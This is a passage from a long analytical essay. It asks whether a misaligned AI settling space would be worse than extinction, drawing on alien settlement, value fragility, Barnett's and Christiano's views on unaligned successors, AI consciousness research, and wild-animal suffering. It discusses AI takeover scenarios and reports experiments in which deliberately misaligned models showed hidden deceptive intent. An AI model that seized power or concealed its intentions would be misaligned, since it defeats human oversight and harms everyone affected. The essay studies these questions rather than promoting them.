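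In 1998, Hanson described one way this could happen. In his scenario, a wave of colonists moves outwards with nobody to enforce claims to empty systems. Some stop at each star to build concert halls, so they advance 1 percent more slowly than the rest. By the time the fast group has covered 100 million light-years, the slow group is a million light-years behind and finds every system ahead of it taken. Hanson concluded that colonists far enough from home would care mainly about whatever kept them at the front.

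Selection could also act between civilizations, because those keener to expand get more territory, but this effect may be tiny. A commenter under Buhler's post pointed out that if something like small black holes can drive ships at almost the speed of light, slightly expansionist civilizations will spread about as fast as extreme ones. If two neighbours start at the same time, one spreading at 99 percent of the speed of light and the other at 98, the faster one gets only 50.3 percent of the line between their home stars.

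Buhler thinks selection within civilizations matters far more than selection between them, unless a civilization locks in its values before the most expansionist groups have had time to win. He expects advanced AI to make competition between these groups faster and fiercer. He also cites Hanson's idea that humans now live in a "dream time", when people can believe and value almost anything and still survive. That might not be true of colonists competing for survival.

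The main counterargument comes from Carl Shulman, who in 2012 compared "Locusts", who want only to expand, with "Eudaimonians", who want as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives. Each new galaxy could support more happy people, so the Eudaimonians have nearly as much reason to expand as the Locusts, and they can claim galaxies first and fill them with happy people later. Naudé quotes a similar argument by Miller and Felton that even a peaceful species may settle its own neighbourhood in self-defence, in case a conquering species evolves elsewhere. If peaceful species expand too, selection for expansion does little to eliminate them.

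Buhler calls Shulman's argument "far from unassailable". One weakness is that it requires the Eudaimonians to still want happy people when the expansion ends, hundreds of millions of years later. An aligned superintelligence could help by holding every colony to the original plan. So a species that solved alignment would have the best chance of escaping selection, if it chose to lock in its values.

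In a reply to another commenter, Buhler imagines an AI that keeps serving its makers as their values change. Some of the makers want to expand whatever the risks, and others only if they can do it safely. If the two groups race, the reckless one tends to win. If the cautious makers join the reckless ones to restrain them, they slow the project and gradually lose their places in it, except for those who stop pressing for safety. The commenter thought that this kind of selection needs many different agents competing over a long period, and has been fairly weak on Earth so far. Buhler agreed about the present, but thought the competition would seriously begin only when people started racing to settle space.

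Shulman's argument also fails when a species' values forbid something it must do to expand. One commenter imagines that the best technology requires covering half of a civilization's planets with computer chips. A species that finds this abhorrent would refuse, and species that don't mind would then overpower it. If there are many routes to the same technology, though, the species that objects can choose another.

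Will Aldred, another commenter, points out that selection begins long before a species settles space. Natural selection and culture shape a species' values, and species prone to destroying themselves die out. Aldred expects a misaligned AI to undo much of the effect of this selection, since its values could be almost anything. Selection for expansion would therefore make aliens more like the AI in one respect, but their values would still reflect the earlier selection, while the AI's mostly would not.

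The aliens would be no better than the AI only if selection removed nearly every concern that diverts resources from expansion. If the winning colonists used one part in a thousand of their resources for good lives, then across a million galaxies that would equal a thousand galaxies used entirely for good lives. Caring only about reaching new stars also stops being an advantage once expanding civilizations have met and no empty space is left.

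### Caring about the wrong things

Aliens who are sentient, caring and in full control of their AI could still waste almost everything by human standards if they pushed slightly different values to extremes. For example, a species might love its young and want them to be safe and content. On its home planet, it might raise them in nurseries that humans would find familiar. With a superintelligence and a billion galaxies, it might decide that the safest and most contented child is one that never wakes, and fill many star systems with sleeping infants.

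How much value such a mistake loses depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose a future needs ten things, such as joy, freedom and discovery, and the aliens fully achieve nine but miss the tenth entirely. They get 90 percent of the possible value if the parts add up, but nothing if the parts multiply. Aliens who got every part half right would score 50 percent under addition and about 0.1 percent under multiplication. MacAskill discusses value as a product of factors in *Better Futures*, where he argues that a near-ideal future is fragile.

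In the symposium Tremlett hosted, MacAskill said that, on views where value grows in proportion to resources, plausibly only a tiny share of the possible ways to use a galaxy come close to the best one. If so, a civilization could settle every galaxy within reach and still create only a tiny fraction of the value it could have.

Aliens could fall far short of the best possible future and still do better than the AI, since achieving 0.1 percent of what is possible is better than achieving nothing. But fragility narrows the gap. If an alien future is worth a thousandth of an ideal one, a one in a thousand chance of an ideal future under the AI would have the same expected value. Soares's estimate of "about 0" for the AI is too imprecise to rule that out.

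Disagreement among the aliens would also limit the damage, whereas an AI with a single goal has no dissenting minority. If one alien in a hundred wanted children who wake up and play, and those aliens controlled a proportional share of the galaxies, 1 percent of the region would hold such children.

Some people avoid the problem of fragility by holding that value has an upper limit. MacAskill gives the example of a large, free and happy society that stays in the solar system until the Sun destroys it in about five billion years. Earth's civilization could reach roughly 10²² other stars, so if value grows in proportion to resources, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. This conclusion conflicts with MacAskill's common-sense intuitions, but he also finds serious problems with views on which each extra unit of resources adds less value.

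If the value of the universe has a low upper limit, aliens could come close to it without using every galaxy well, but displacement would then hardly matter. On Finnveden's averages, aliens hold about 95 percent of the reachable universe even when an AI from Earth expands. If some of those civilizations are good, they may already bring the universe close to the limit. Even wonderful aliens would then add almost nothing by settling the few percent that the AI takes, so alien settlement of Earth's region could be no better than the AI's.

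### Whether humanity is a typical civilization

Most of these doubts apply to humanity too. Humans may lose control of their AI, compete until only expansion matters, or fill galaxies with something they were wrong to want. Humans are sentient, but their digital successors might not be. Someone who dismisses alien settlement for these reasons needs to explain why a human future would be better.

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché starts from the hypothesis that other civilizations would on average produce about as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth. He calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, and it is the second half of the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis. He gives two main reasons for it. We may know too little about how a species' origins affect the distant future to predict that one species will do better than another. And if reaching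 space is very hard, similar pressures may have shaped every species that manages it.

The hypothesis could be false if we already know of something unusual about humans that makes their future better or worse. It would also be false for someone who cares only about realizing their own precise values, expects humans to realize them, and thinks alien values vary much more widely. Finnveden suggests that if there are no objective moral truths, we have some reason to expect less from aliens, because other humans are more likely to share our values. He is unsure how strong this reason is, since goals may converge across species.

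The evidence about human character is mixed. Brian Tomasik, whom Riché quotes, suggests that a civilization descended from bonobos might have been more compassionate than ours, and one descended from chimpanzees or killer whales much less so. He thinks a random replacement for humans would probably be less compassionate, because humans value compassion highly and another species probably values something else more. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and partly to animals. But they have also committed genocides and built factory farms, and they are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. He concludes that arguments on either side will very likely not be robust, since we have only one species to study.

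If Riché is right, displacement is a much greater loss than Soares's ranking implies, because taking a galaxy from aliens is on average about as bad as taking one from humans. But alien settlement would then be only as promising as human settlement. Someone who gives humans a 10 percent chance of a good future, and sees nothing unusual about them, should give a random alien civilization about the same chance.

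### Whether leaving space to aliens is like releasing the AI

Riché put the hypothesis to the participants in Tremlett's symposium. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found it implausible. He said he had at least some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do, and he thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the hypothesis was about how good each future would be on average, not about how much anyone could improve it. John did not think he had misunderstood. But having influence over the human future is a reason to work on it, and doesn't show that a civilization beyond our influence would do worse.

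MacAskill was sympathetic to Riché's view but raised a difficulty. If people can make Earth's future much better or worse by what they do now, that future has several possible values, and choosing one to assign to the aliens seems arbitrary. He suggested asking how humanity's prospects compare with those of a random civilization, since they might be quite a bit better or worse. Riché answered that the problem is probably small as long as human efforts change the value by less than about 1 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for working on alignment, that success or failure would change the value of the future enormously.

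John asked Riché about "just building and letting misaligned AGI loose", which seemed to John fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over. Riché replied that humans and aliens are both intelligent species with some chance of aligning their AI to good values, so if we can't predict how they differ, we should expect similar outcomes from each. A misaligned AI does not belong to that group, and Riché considers releasing one strongly negative.

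Riché's distinction seems right as long as a reasonable number of species succeed. Space left to aliens may go to a species that succeeds, while a misaligned AI is already a failure. On Soares's figures, the aliens have about a 29 percent chance of a future that is Pretty Good or better, and the AI has almost none. The aliens' chance is still about 8 percent in the more pessimistic illustration, in which 82 percent of species fail. John's comparison would be close to correct if nearly every species lost control of its AI, or if a misaligned AI could build something about as valuable as what evolved aliens would.

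## Whether the misaligned AI's own future could have value

Riché values a misaligned AI's future at 0, and Soares gives it almost no chance of being Pretty Good or better. The argument still holds if the value is above zero, but not if it is high, because the AI would hold more space than aliens would have recovered. If the recovered share is 0.6 and an alien galaxy is worth 1 on average, the AI is as bad as open extinction when each of its galaxies is worth 0.6, and the pandemic is worse if they are worth more.

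### Moral patients and good successors

An AI might be what philosophers call a moral patient, a being that matters morally, as an animal does, because it can suffer. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano distinguished this from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. An AI could have either property without the other. A conscious paperclip maximizer that suffered when someone thwarted it would deserve some concern, but it would not be good to let it fill a billion galaxies with paperclips. A machine that felt nothing would have no welfare to protect, but if it wanted to fill space with happy people, the future it created could be wonderful.

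Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more in the long run than its welfare, because they determine what happens to the galaxies. He worries that compassionate people who care about an AI's welfare will come to be pleased with whatever it chooses to do, especially once companies can build AIs to seem sympathetic. People who feel this way often think of AIs as humanity's children, but he thinks comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

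In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) also treat these as separate concerns. They argue that developers should avoid creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity and avoid mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration. If people create AIs that merit such consideration, they argue, avoiding both would be extremely challenging. But an AI that deserves good treatment might still use space worse than aliens would.

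### A successor from a simulated civilization

Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be worth accepting. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future has to be worth at least 90 percent of an aligned AI's. This threshold is a little higher if good aliens would settle the space after extinction, because their future would have some value.

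His example is a deliberately implausible way to build an AI. Humans simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent civilization. When the simulated people are slightly less advanced than we are, humans show them the real world and hand it over. Because the simulated people run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, they would soon overtake us. They would also be less likely to fall far behind any AI they built, which might make alignment easier for them.

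If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and get another from whoever was simulating it, and nobody would have to accept a 10 percent risk of extinction. But a ruthless civilization would take the new planet and keep the old one. Christiano proposed testing the simulated people and freeing only those who would make the same offer to others. If one civilization in ten passed, humans would need about ten attempts. He added that we might be the ones in the simulation, in which case being generous could get us freed.

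A reader objected that predicting how an alien society would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone who could rerun evolution could test the society under many conditions and even recruit members to explain it. Another reader worried that the simulated people might build their own AI, aligned or not. Christiano conceded that the plan was hopelessly impractical, but he wanted to show that good successors are possible so that people would try to work out which AIs qualify.

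The example relies on the successor having a history like ours. If an AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as humans, Christiano would find it compelling to treat it as we would want to be treated in its place. He doubts that small differences, such as planets 10 percent smaller, would matter much morally. But a society that evolved in a simulation resembles an alien species much more than it resembles an AI trained on text and puzzles. His reasoning therefore supports leaving space to evolved aliens, but gives little reason to leave it to the kind of AI that people are likely to lose control of.

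Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 percent of the expected value people lose by failing to build aligned ones. He said that more thought could lower this to 0 or raise it above 90 percent.

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one. With an aligned AI, people could take as long as they liked to decide what they valued and could still hand over control to a different kind of mind later, whereas they could not undo an earlier handover. He was also wary of giving people an excuse to hope for the best, since nothing would correct them if they were wrong.

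Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more willing to hand control to AIs that pursue the good, even if the results seem alien. It argues that the default future is likely to be far from ideal, and that human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway. It also suggests a compromise in which present values govern the space around Earth and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. But these arguments are about AIs that pursue the good, and a misaligned AI that seized power might pursue anything.

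### Barnett's case for unaligned AIs

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued that a total utilitarian has little reason to think unaligned AIs would create a much worse future than humans with aligned ones. A total utilitarian counts welfare no matter whose it is, so aligning AIs with human wishes increases the total only if it leads to more conscious beings or better lives. Barnett found only weak reasons to expect that.

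He pointed out that a mind can enjoy pursuing an odd goal. A luxury wristwatch is a fairly arbitrary thing to want, but someone who longs for one can still be delighted to get it. A civilization of conscious paperclip makers could be just as delighted by paperclips. Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds, partly because most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and machines could process information in the same way.

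He also thinks humans are not very utilitarian. People breed farm animals to eat them, and many people are having fewer children. Most people would rather preserve a wilderness than cover it with data centres, even if they could house immense numbers of happy digital minds there. Barnett expects humans with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend mainly on whether conscious or non-conscious AIs did the work more cheaply, as it would in an economy run by unaligned AIs. A small population of very rich humans might have less total welfare than a far larger population of poorer AIs.

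Barnett argued that the value of alignment to a total utilitarian is very uncertain, and plausibly about neutral. He still regards an AI takeover that kills everyone alive as a tragedy, and thinks alignment is clearly good for people who exist now.

This argument works best for an economy of many minds. A single AI that turned its territory into titanium cubes would be only one beneficiary, however many galaxies it used. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences even if nobody is conscious, but they would still compare one satisfied mind with perhaps trillions of satisfied aliens. The AI's future would have more value than the aliens' only if a preference counted for more when satisfying it took more matter.

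### Value that someone creates on purpose

One critic in the comments thought ordinary economic activity would supply very little of the future's value. An AI that designs computer chips might have pleasant experiences, but nobody would have designed it to have them. Someone trying to create the best possible lives could get far more value from the same computer. Suppose 99 of every 100 galaxies go to ordinary purposes and each produces 1 unit of value as a side effect, while the remaining one goes to people trying to create good lives and produces 1,000. That one galaxy would supply 91 percent of the total value.

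The critic also thought altruists might get more than their share of computing power. Suppose 90 percent of resources belong to people who mostly compete for status. They might bid up the price of land on Earth or the best-looking stars and have little use for vast amounts of computing power. Altruists with the other 10 percent could then buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Barnett replied that an AI adds as much happiness by making itself intensely happy as by making someone else equally happy. The critic answered that selfish beings would produce far less happiness overall unless they also wanted to create more beings. Ten billion selfish humans would have little use for a billion galaxies. A selfish AI's behavior is harder to predict. If it regarded its copies as itself, it might fill every galaxy with happy copies.

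Christiano had made a similar point under his own essay. He expected little value to result if an AI wanted some object to exist and the object happened to be conscious, because nobody would be choosing the objects for the quality of their experiences. This seems right if the best use of a computer is hundreds of times better than an ordinary use. The critic thought that even an AI trying to create good experiences could disagree with humans about which were best, and so could easily do a hundred times worse by human standards with the same computing power. The same could be true of aliens.

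Another critic used a simple model to explain why someone should prefer humans to unaligned AIs. In the model, there are a million possible moral outlooks, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each human outlook equal weight, so yours gets a thousandth of the future. An unaligned AI's outlooks are drawn at random from the whole million, so yours gets a millionth on average.

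Barnett replied that each new human generation could also have different values, and that hardly anyone was a utilitarian a thousand years ago. The critic expected future humans to stay closer to our values than an AI would, because people feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which probably helps explain why some of them become utilitarians. Barnett thought unaligned AIs would probably feel pleasure and pain too.

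The model gives no reason to prefer aliens to the AI. A random alien species would also have outlooks drawn from the million, so your outlook would get an expected millionth of its future too. Aliens do better only if an evolved species is more likely to share our outlooks than a trained AI is.

### Whether human writing brings an AI closer to us

Natural selection shaped both humans and aliens, but a language model is connected to humanity through its training. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about justice and descriptions of grief. Barnett therefore expects an unaligned AI's preferences to be similar, though not identical, to those in its training data. If he is right, an AI might be more like us than an alien species is.

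However, an AI can predict people well without sharing their goals. Barnett accepts that it could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, but he sees little reason to expect it to have goals as strange as maximizing paperclips.

After this first stage, developers train the model to act as a helpful assistant with a fairly consistent character. One participant in an online discussion said they would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, than by a randomly chosen human. The participant also doubted that humans are good at applying their morals to radically new situations.

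*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* presents how well developers have aligned current systems as somewhat reassuring. But it acknowledges that these systems' good behaviour may come from a mix of strange drives, which would make it harder for people to predict what an AI would do in a new situation. An AI could therefore behave well in every conversation and still build something worthless if it controlled a galaxy.

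Researchers can now look for some of what a model represents but does not express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identify internal patterns for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic invited outside experts to assess the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, these experts (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) report that when the researchers gave a model fabricated search results, its internal patterns included ones for "fake" and "fraud", even though its answer did not necessarily mention either. The experts also report that models the researchers had deliberately made misaligned showed internal signs of deceptive intent that nobody could have inferred from the prompt.

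Asking a model about its values may therefore not reveal everything that affects its behaviour. Dehaene and colleagues also note that the later stage of training gives the model the assistant's perspective, which the original text predictor lacks. Gurnee and colleagues developed a way to train these internal patterns directly to improve a model's alignment. So developers can change a model's character to some extent, and how closely an AI resembles humans may depend heavily on what developers do after it has learned from human writing.

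None of this shows what a later superintelligence would want. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. A superintelligence might have had far more training on technical tasks, and it could revise its goals on reflection. An AI that seized power would also probably be atypical, since its developers evidently failed to give it values that would have stopped it. But humans who seize power can still love music or their children, so the AI might also have kept something of value from its training.

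An AI could acquire human concerns from human writing, which aliens don't have, and this is a reason to doubt Soares's estimate of almost no overlap. It is hard to say whether learning from our writing would bring an AI closer to human concerns than evolving as we did would bring aliens, because we have never met an alien or a superintelligence trained on our writing.

### Whether the AI would have experiences

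In his 2022 essay, Soares thought it about 90 percent likely that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1 percent would be conscious. This implies at most about an 11 percent chance that any one of them would be conscious, even if all of them were in the remaining 10 percent of cases. One commenter compared such estimates to fan fiction, since nobody has observed a superintelligence or explained why any physical process produces experience. That is a good reason for uncertainty, but 90 percent confidence that so few would be conscious is then hard to justify too. The estimate also may not apply to an AI trained on human writing, which is not a random superintelligence.

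Gurnee and colleagues' work is relevant because of global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who is aware of planning where to shop but not of the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

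The researchers looked for something similar in a language model by measuring how strongly different patterns of internal activity affected the words it later produced, averaged over many contexts. The patterns they identified account for less than 10 percent of the variation in any layer of the network. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the patterns represented 9 and then 7, although the model wrote neither number.

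They could also change the model's answers by replacing one pattern with another. When they replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but still continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, they gave the model a description that implied France and told it to name a different country. Removing the pattern for France from some of the network's earlier layers made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. The patterns seem to be needed for deliberate control but much less for routine processing, like conscious information in people.

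Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, are impressed by the parallels. In their view, being conscious of something just means that information about it has entered the workspace, and this definition doesn't exclude machines. But they also describe large differences. The model has no body that can signal pleasure or pain, no lasting memory of its conversations, and little activity when nobody is using it. They find it very hard to imagine what it would be like to be conscious for one short conversation and then switch off.

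Their fellow commentators at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AIs could be conscious, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models to come from research on the models' internal mechanisms. But they remain very uncertain whether these models experience anything, because having information available for reasoning and report is conceptually different from feeling something. People who think it obvious that a language model with a workspace still feels nothing may even take the findings as evidence against the theory.

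The workspace developed during training without anyone designing it, which may be the most important finding for predicting later AIs. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace could be a universal solution to reasoning flexibly, so that brains and machines both arrive at it. If they are right and nearly every superintelligence would have one, someone who gives a 30 percent chance that a workspace is enough for experience should give a random superintelligence at least about a 30 percent chance of being conscious. That is almost three times the most that Soares's estimate allows, though people who think a workspace has nothing to do with experience can keep his figure.

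A superintelligence might not keep the mind it started with, though. In Soares's parable, the AI has itself taken apart, because keeping a mind to enjoy the puppet shows would leave fewer resources for making them. So even if the AI that took over Earth was conscious, there might be nothing conscious in its galaxies a billion years later. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a sentient superintelligence would be unlikely to want to fill the universe with flourishing sentient minds. And if it did create sentient minds, they might suffer.

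### How good the AI's future would have to be

A participant in another online discussion guessed that a future under human control would be worth about two-thirds as much as one under the participant's own control, and a future under misaligned AI about a ninth as much, which makes the AI's future worth about a sixth as much as the human one. The participant thought the AI's future would be considerably better than nobody ever making much use of the galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than having no settlers from Earth, because aliens might use the space.

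These fractions leave out acausal trade, in which civilizations that can never communicate each do something the others would value, because they expect the others to reason the same way. The participant thought perhaps half the value of a misaligned AI's future might come from such trade. Another participant suspected the AI's future would be worse than nothing on balance, partly because of suffering and partly because the AI might have a bad influence on distant civilizations.

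If the AI's future is worth a sixth of a human one and aliens would recover two-thirds of the region, the AI does better than open extinction only if an alien galaxy is worth less than a quarter of a human one. Soares's intuition that alien futures are worth far less than human ones could easily put it below that, which would make displacement a gain. But it would be odd to combine that intuition with the estimate of a sixth, because the people who made them disagree about how much value survives when a mind's goals differ from ours. If an AI with partly accidental goals could achieve a sixth of what humans would, there is little reason to think an evolved species would achieve only a hundredth. And anyone who thinks aliens would achieve that little, because a good future requires so many things to go right, should expect even less from the AI unless human writing gives it more of what matters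 than evolution gives aliens.

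## Whether ending alien biospheres would reduce suffering

Most of the living things an expanding AI reached would probably not belong to a civilization. If some planets have animals that feel pain, an AI that took those planets apart would end any suffering there, and one that arrived before animals evolved would prevent it. A pandemic on Earth would do neither, so some people might think the AI was the less bad catastrophe for everyone outside Earth.

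People drawn to this thought usually hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, which gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. On the strictest version, negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, so an empty world is at least as good as any other. Milder versions count happiness but give suffering more weight, or hold that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst agony. On other versions, we have strong reason not to create miserable beings but no reason to create happy ones.

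In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asks whether a paperclip maximizer would reduce suffering by wiping out wild animals on other planets as it spread. He answers "maybe" but gives reasons for doubt.

1. Natural selection tends to produce far more young than can survive, so most animals die early.
2. Alien planets with sentient animals share this pattern.
3. The suffering on such planets outweighs the enjoyment.
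4. A misaligned AI would end or prevent this suffering by using the planets for something else.

Conclusion: the AI does some good that open extinction does not.

How much suffering there must be for the third step to hold depends on one's ethics. If a biosphere contained 100 units of enjoyment and 20 of suffering, someone who weighs the two equally should be glad it exists. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight should regret it, since the suffering would count as 200 against 100, and a negative utilitarian should regret any biosphere that contains suffering. The balance of pleasure and pain in nature therefore matters most to people who give happiness substantial weight. If suffering predominates, an ordinary utilitarian should accept the third step too.

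### Preventing life and killing animals

The AI might reach a planet that has only microbes and turn it into probes, so that no animal ever evolves there. Or it might destroy oceans full of animals. Many people would judge these acts very differently.

For negative utilitarians, who add up suffering, killing a planet's animals differs from preventing future ones from being born only in the suffering that the killing causes. If the animals live for a year on average, and the planet could have supported them for another billion years, those alive when the AI arrives are about a billionth of those it stops from suffering. Their deaths might be painful, especially if the AI blocked the star's light and let the planet freeze, but that pain would be tiny compared with the suffering the AI prevented.

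Other suffering-focused views distinguish killing animals from preventing their births. If frustrated desires are what is bad, killing an animal that wants to go on living is bad for it, but preventing its birth frustrates no desire. Someone who prioritizes suffering but also believes in rights can say that living animals have a right not to be killed, while animals that never exist have no rights to violate. People with either view could approve of the AI ending a biosphere that contains only microbes but condemn it for ending one that contains animals.

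A strict person-affecting view gives no reason even to prevent the birth of miserable animals. If happy aliens are not harmed by never being born, miserable animals do not benefit from it either. Many people find this hard to accept because they think there is a reason to prevent a life of agony, but they then have to explain why there is no matching reason to create a life of joy.

### Ng's case that suffering predominates

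The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made an influential case for pessimism about nature in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), which proposed a science of animal welfare, defined as enjoyment minus suffering. He started from the number of young that animals produce. A dog has about seven pups in a litter, a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs, and a common scallop releases about two million eggs at a time. In a stable population, on average only one daughter per mother survives to breed. Most of the rest starve or are killed by predators, and in many species most of the males that grow up never mate. Ng found it difficult to imagine that such a life could be good on balance.

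He illustrated the problem with a parent that has ten young. Three survive to breed and have lives worth 2 units each, while the other seven have lives worth −1 each, so the brood's total is −1. If a parent has five young and two survive, the total is +1. The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If an early death made a life worth −0.5 instead of −1, the larger brood would total +2.5.

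Ng also tried to derive the conclusion from natural selection. On his account, feelings reward animals for doing what helps their genes and punish them for failing. Producing feelings uses some of the body's resources, and each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the last. Selection should therefore maximize the difference between how success and failure feel for a given total use of resources.

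If *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, suffering uses biological resources *n* times as often as enjoyment does, so evolution favors less intense suffering in each case. Ng thought that each failure would cause less suffering than each success would cause enjoyment, but that failures would be so numerous that total suffering would still be greater. He called this result the Buddhist Premise, and acknowledged that it was controversial and that its assumptions needed further scrutiny.

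### The error in the derivation

Twenty-four years later, Ng and the economist Zach Groff found that the last step does not follow. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, keep the model's condition for the best use of resources, which is

*n* × *E*′(*C*ₑ) = *S*′(*C*ₛ).

Here *C*ₑ is the amount of resources a successful animal has evolved to use for enjoyment, *C*ₛ is the amount a failing animal has evolved to use for suffering, and *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of resources would produce. Under this condition, each failing animal suffers less as failures become more common. Total suffering may rise or fall, depending on how quickly the returns to additional resources diminish.

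The table shows three cases in which 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds. The last uses an example curve from Groff and Ng, and the other two follow from the same condition. All three have diminishing returns, as Ng assumed.

| How feeling grows with spending | Suffering of one failing animal, compared with the enjoyment of one successful animal | Total suffering, compared with total enjoyment |
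|---|---|---|
| Cube root | one-tenth | 10 times as much |
| Square root | one-hundredth | the same |
| Three-quarter power | one-millionth | one ten-thousandth as much |

Nobody knows which curve is right. Groff and Ng tentatively suggest a logarithmic one, because perception often works that way. People find it about as easy to tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one as to tell 100 centimetres from 110. On a logarithmic curve, either suffering or enjoyment can predominate, but the balance shifts towards suffering as evolution devotes more resources to feelings overall. If the amount of resources reflects how intensely a species experiences things, animals with richer minds may have worse lives. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to think that nature contains either more suffering than enjoyment or less.

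The correction matters more for alien animals than for those on Earth. Ng's derivation used only general assumptions about selection and the resources feelings use, so if it had worked, it would have applied to any planet where feelings evolved that way. Without it, we have to reason by analogy from Earth's animals.

### Why the correction offers limited comfort

Under the corrected model, very common misfortunes should hurt less, because intense suffering is wasteful if it is constant and the animal can do nothing about its cause. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an EA Forum post, argues that this reasoning is a poor guide to much of what animals feel.

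Most sea turtles, for example, die soon after hatching, but a turtle that survives may need its limbs for another 50 to 80 years, so it benefits from pain that teaches it to protect them. It isn't evident how evolution could delay that pain until after the dangerous first weeks. A baby turtle in a bird's beak may therefore suffer as much as an adult would, even though such deaths are common. According to the post, reduced pain is more plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and so have little long-term use for healthy limbs.

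Unlike the pain of an injury, hunger and fear keep an animal looking for food or watching for predators, and an animal that got used to constant hunger would stop foraging. Some suffering has no function. Internal parasites can cause months of pain that the host can do nothing about, and natural selection does little to protect old animals from arthritis because they have already bred. No equally common accident leaves animals blissful for months, since a blissful animal would probably neglect to eat.

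These are good reasons not to take the correction as evidence that nature is pleasant. The post doesn't claim to show that suffering predominates either. It recommends learning about the balance by studying representative animals closely, which nobody can do for animals on other planets.

### Whether an early death makes a life bad

*Most animals have bad lives*, another EA Forum essay, defends the pessimistic view without a model of evolution. It argues that most animals live so briefly that nothing good in their lives could outweigh a painful death, just as a person would not accept ten minutes of torture for an extra week of life.

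This argument assumes that the animal can feel its death and that the death is drawn out. Many of a scallop's two million offspring die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything. If only one in a thousand lives long enough to become sentient, counting eggs overstates the number of sufferers a thousandfold. A young fish that feeds for two weeks before a larger fish swallows it may suffer for only a few seconds. Whether its life was bad depends on what those two weeks were like, and we can infer little about them from the number of its siblings.

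The philosopher Walter Veit is sceptical of confident claims that wild animals live terrible lives. In *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, Veit (2025) recalls that he and Heather Browning argued that this common belief lacks empirical support, though they did not claim that wild lives were wonderful. Fear keeps animals away from predators, and frustration spurs them to defend food and territory. But Veit admits that a useful feeling may not improve an animal's life overall. An anxious animal may live longer without being any happier, since selection favours reproduction rather than happiness.

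Veit also thinks that good and bad feelings probably evolve together, because an animal needs both to weigh risks against rewards. If so, an AI that ended a great deal of alien suffering would also end a great deal of alien enjoyment. Negative utilitarians can ignore that loss, but for anyone who counts it, the third step is unproven even on Earth.

### What one biosphere says about others

No population can grow forever, so on any planet each breeding animal leaves about one breeding successor on average, and the rest of the young never breed. But the number of extra young can vary enormously. On Earth, elephants have a few calves in a lifetime and scallops release millions of eggs, and alien animals might mostly resemble either.

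Earth is also a biased sample. Humans could only have evolved on a planet that produced complex animals, so we would find ourselves on one even if such planets were extremely rare. For most of its history, Earth had life but no animals. Ng notes that the most complex organism 1.5 billion years ago was probably not much more complex than an amoeba. If evolution needs several hard steps, as in Hanson's model, planets that never get beyond microbes may far outnumber planets with animals. Tomasik expects most alien life to be something like bacteria or plants. On those planets, there would probably be no suffering for the AI to end.

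It seems reasonable to expect some suffering on planets where complex animals evolve. Veit thinks that pleasure and pain were close to necessary for the evolution of complex bodies, because an animal with many needs has to weigh those needs against each other somehow. He concedes that unconscious processes might have done this instead. Tomasik points to signs that consciousness evolved more than once on Earth, which would make it more likely elsewhere. It is much harder to say how common planets with complex animals are, or how the animals' suffering compares with their enjoyment.

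### What aliens might have done for the animals

The AI should get credit only for preventing suffering that would otherwise have continued. After open extinction, aliens would eventually settle about two-thirds of the space the AI would have taken, on Finnveden's averages. Suppose the AI would reach an inhabited planet in 1 billion years and alien settlers would reach it in 1.5 billion. If the settlers would have dismantled the planet too, the AI prevents only half a billion years of animal life. If they would have kept it as a nature reserve, the AI also prevents the animal life that would have continued there afterwards.

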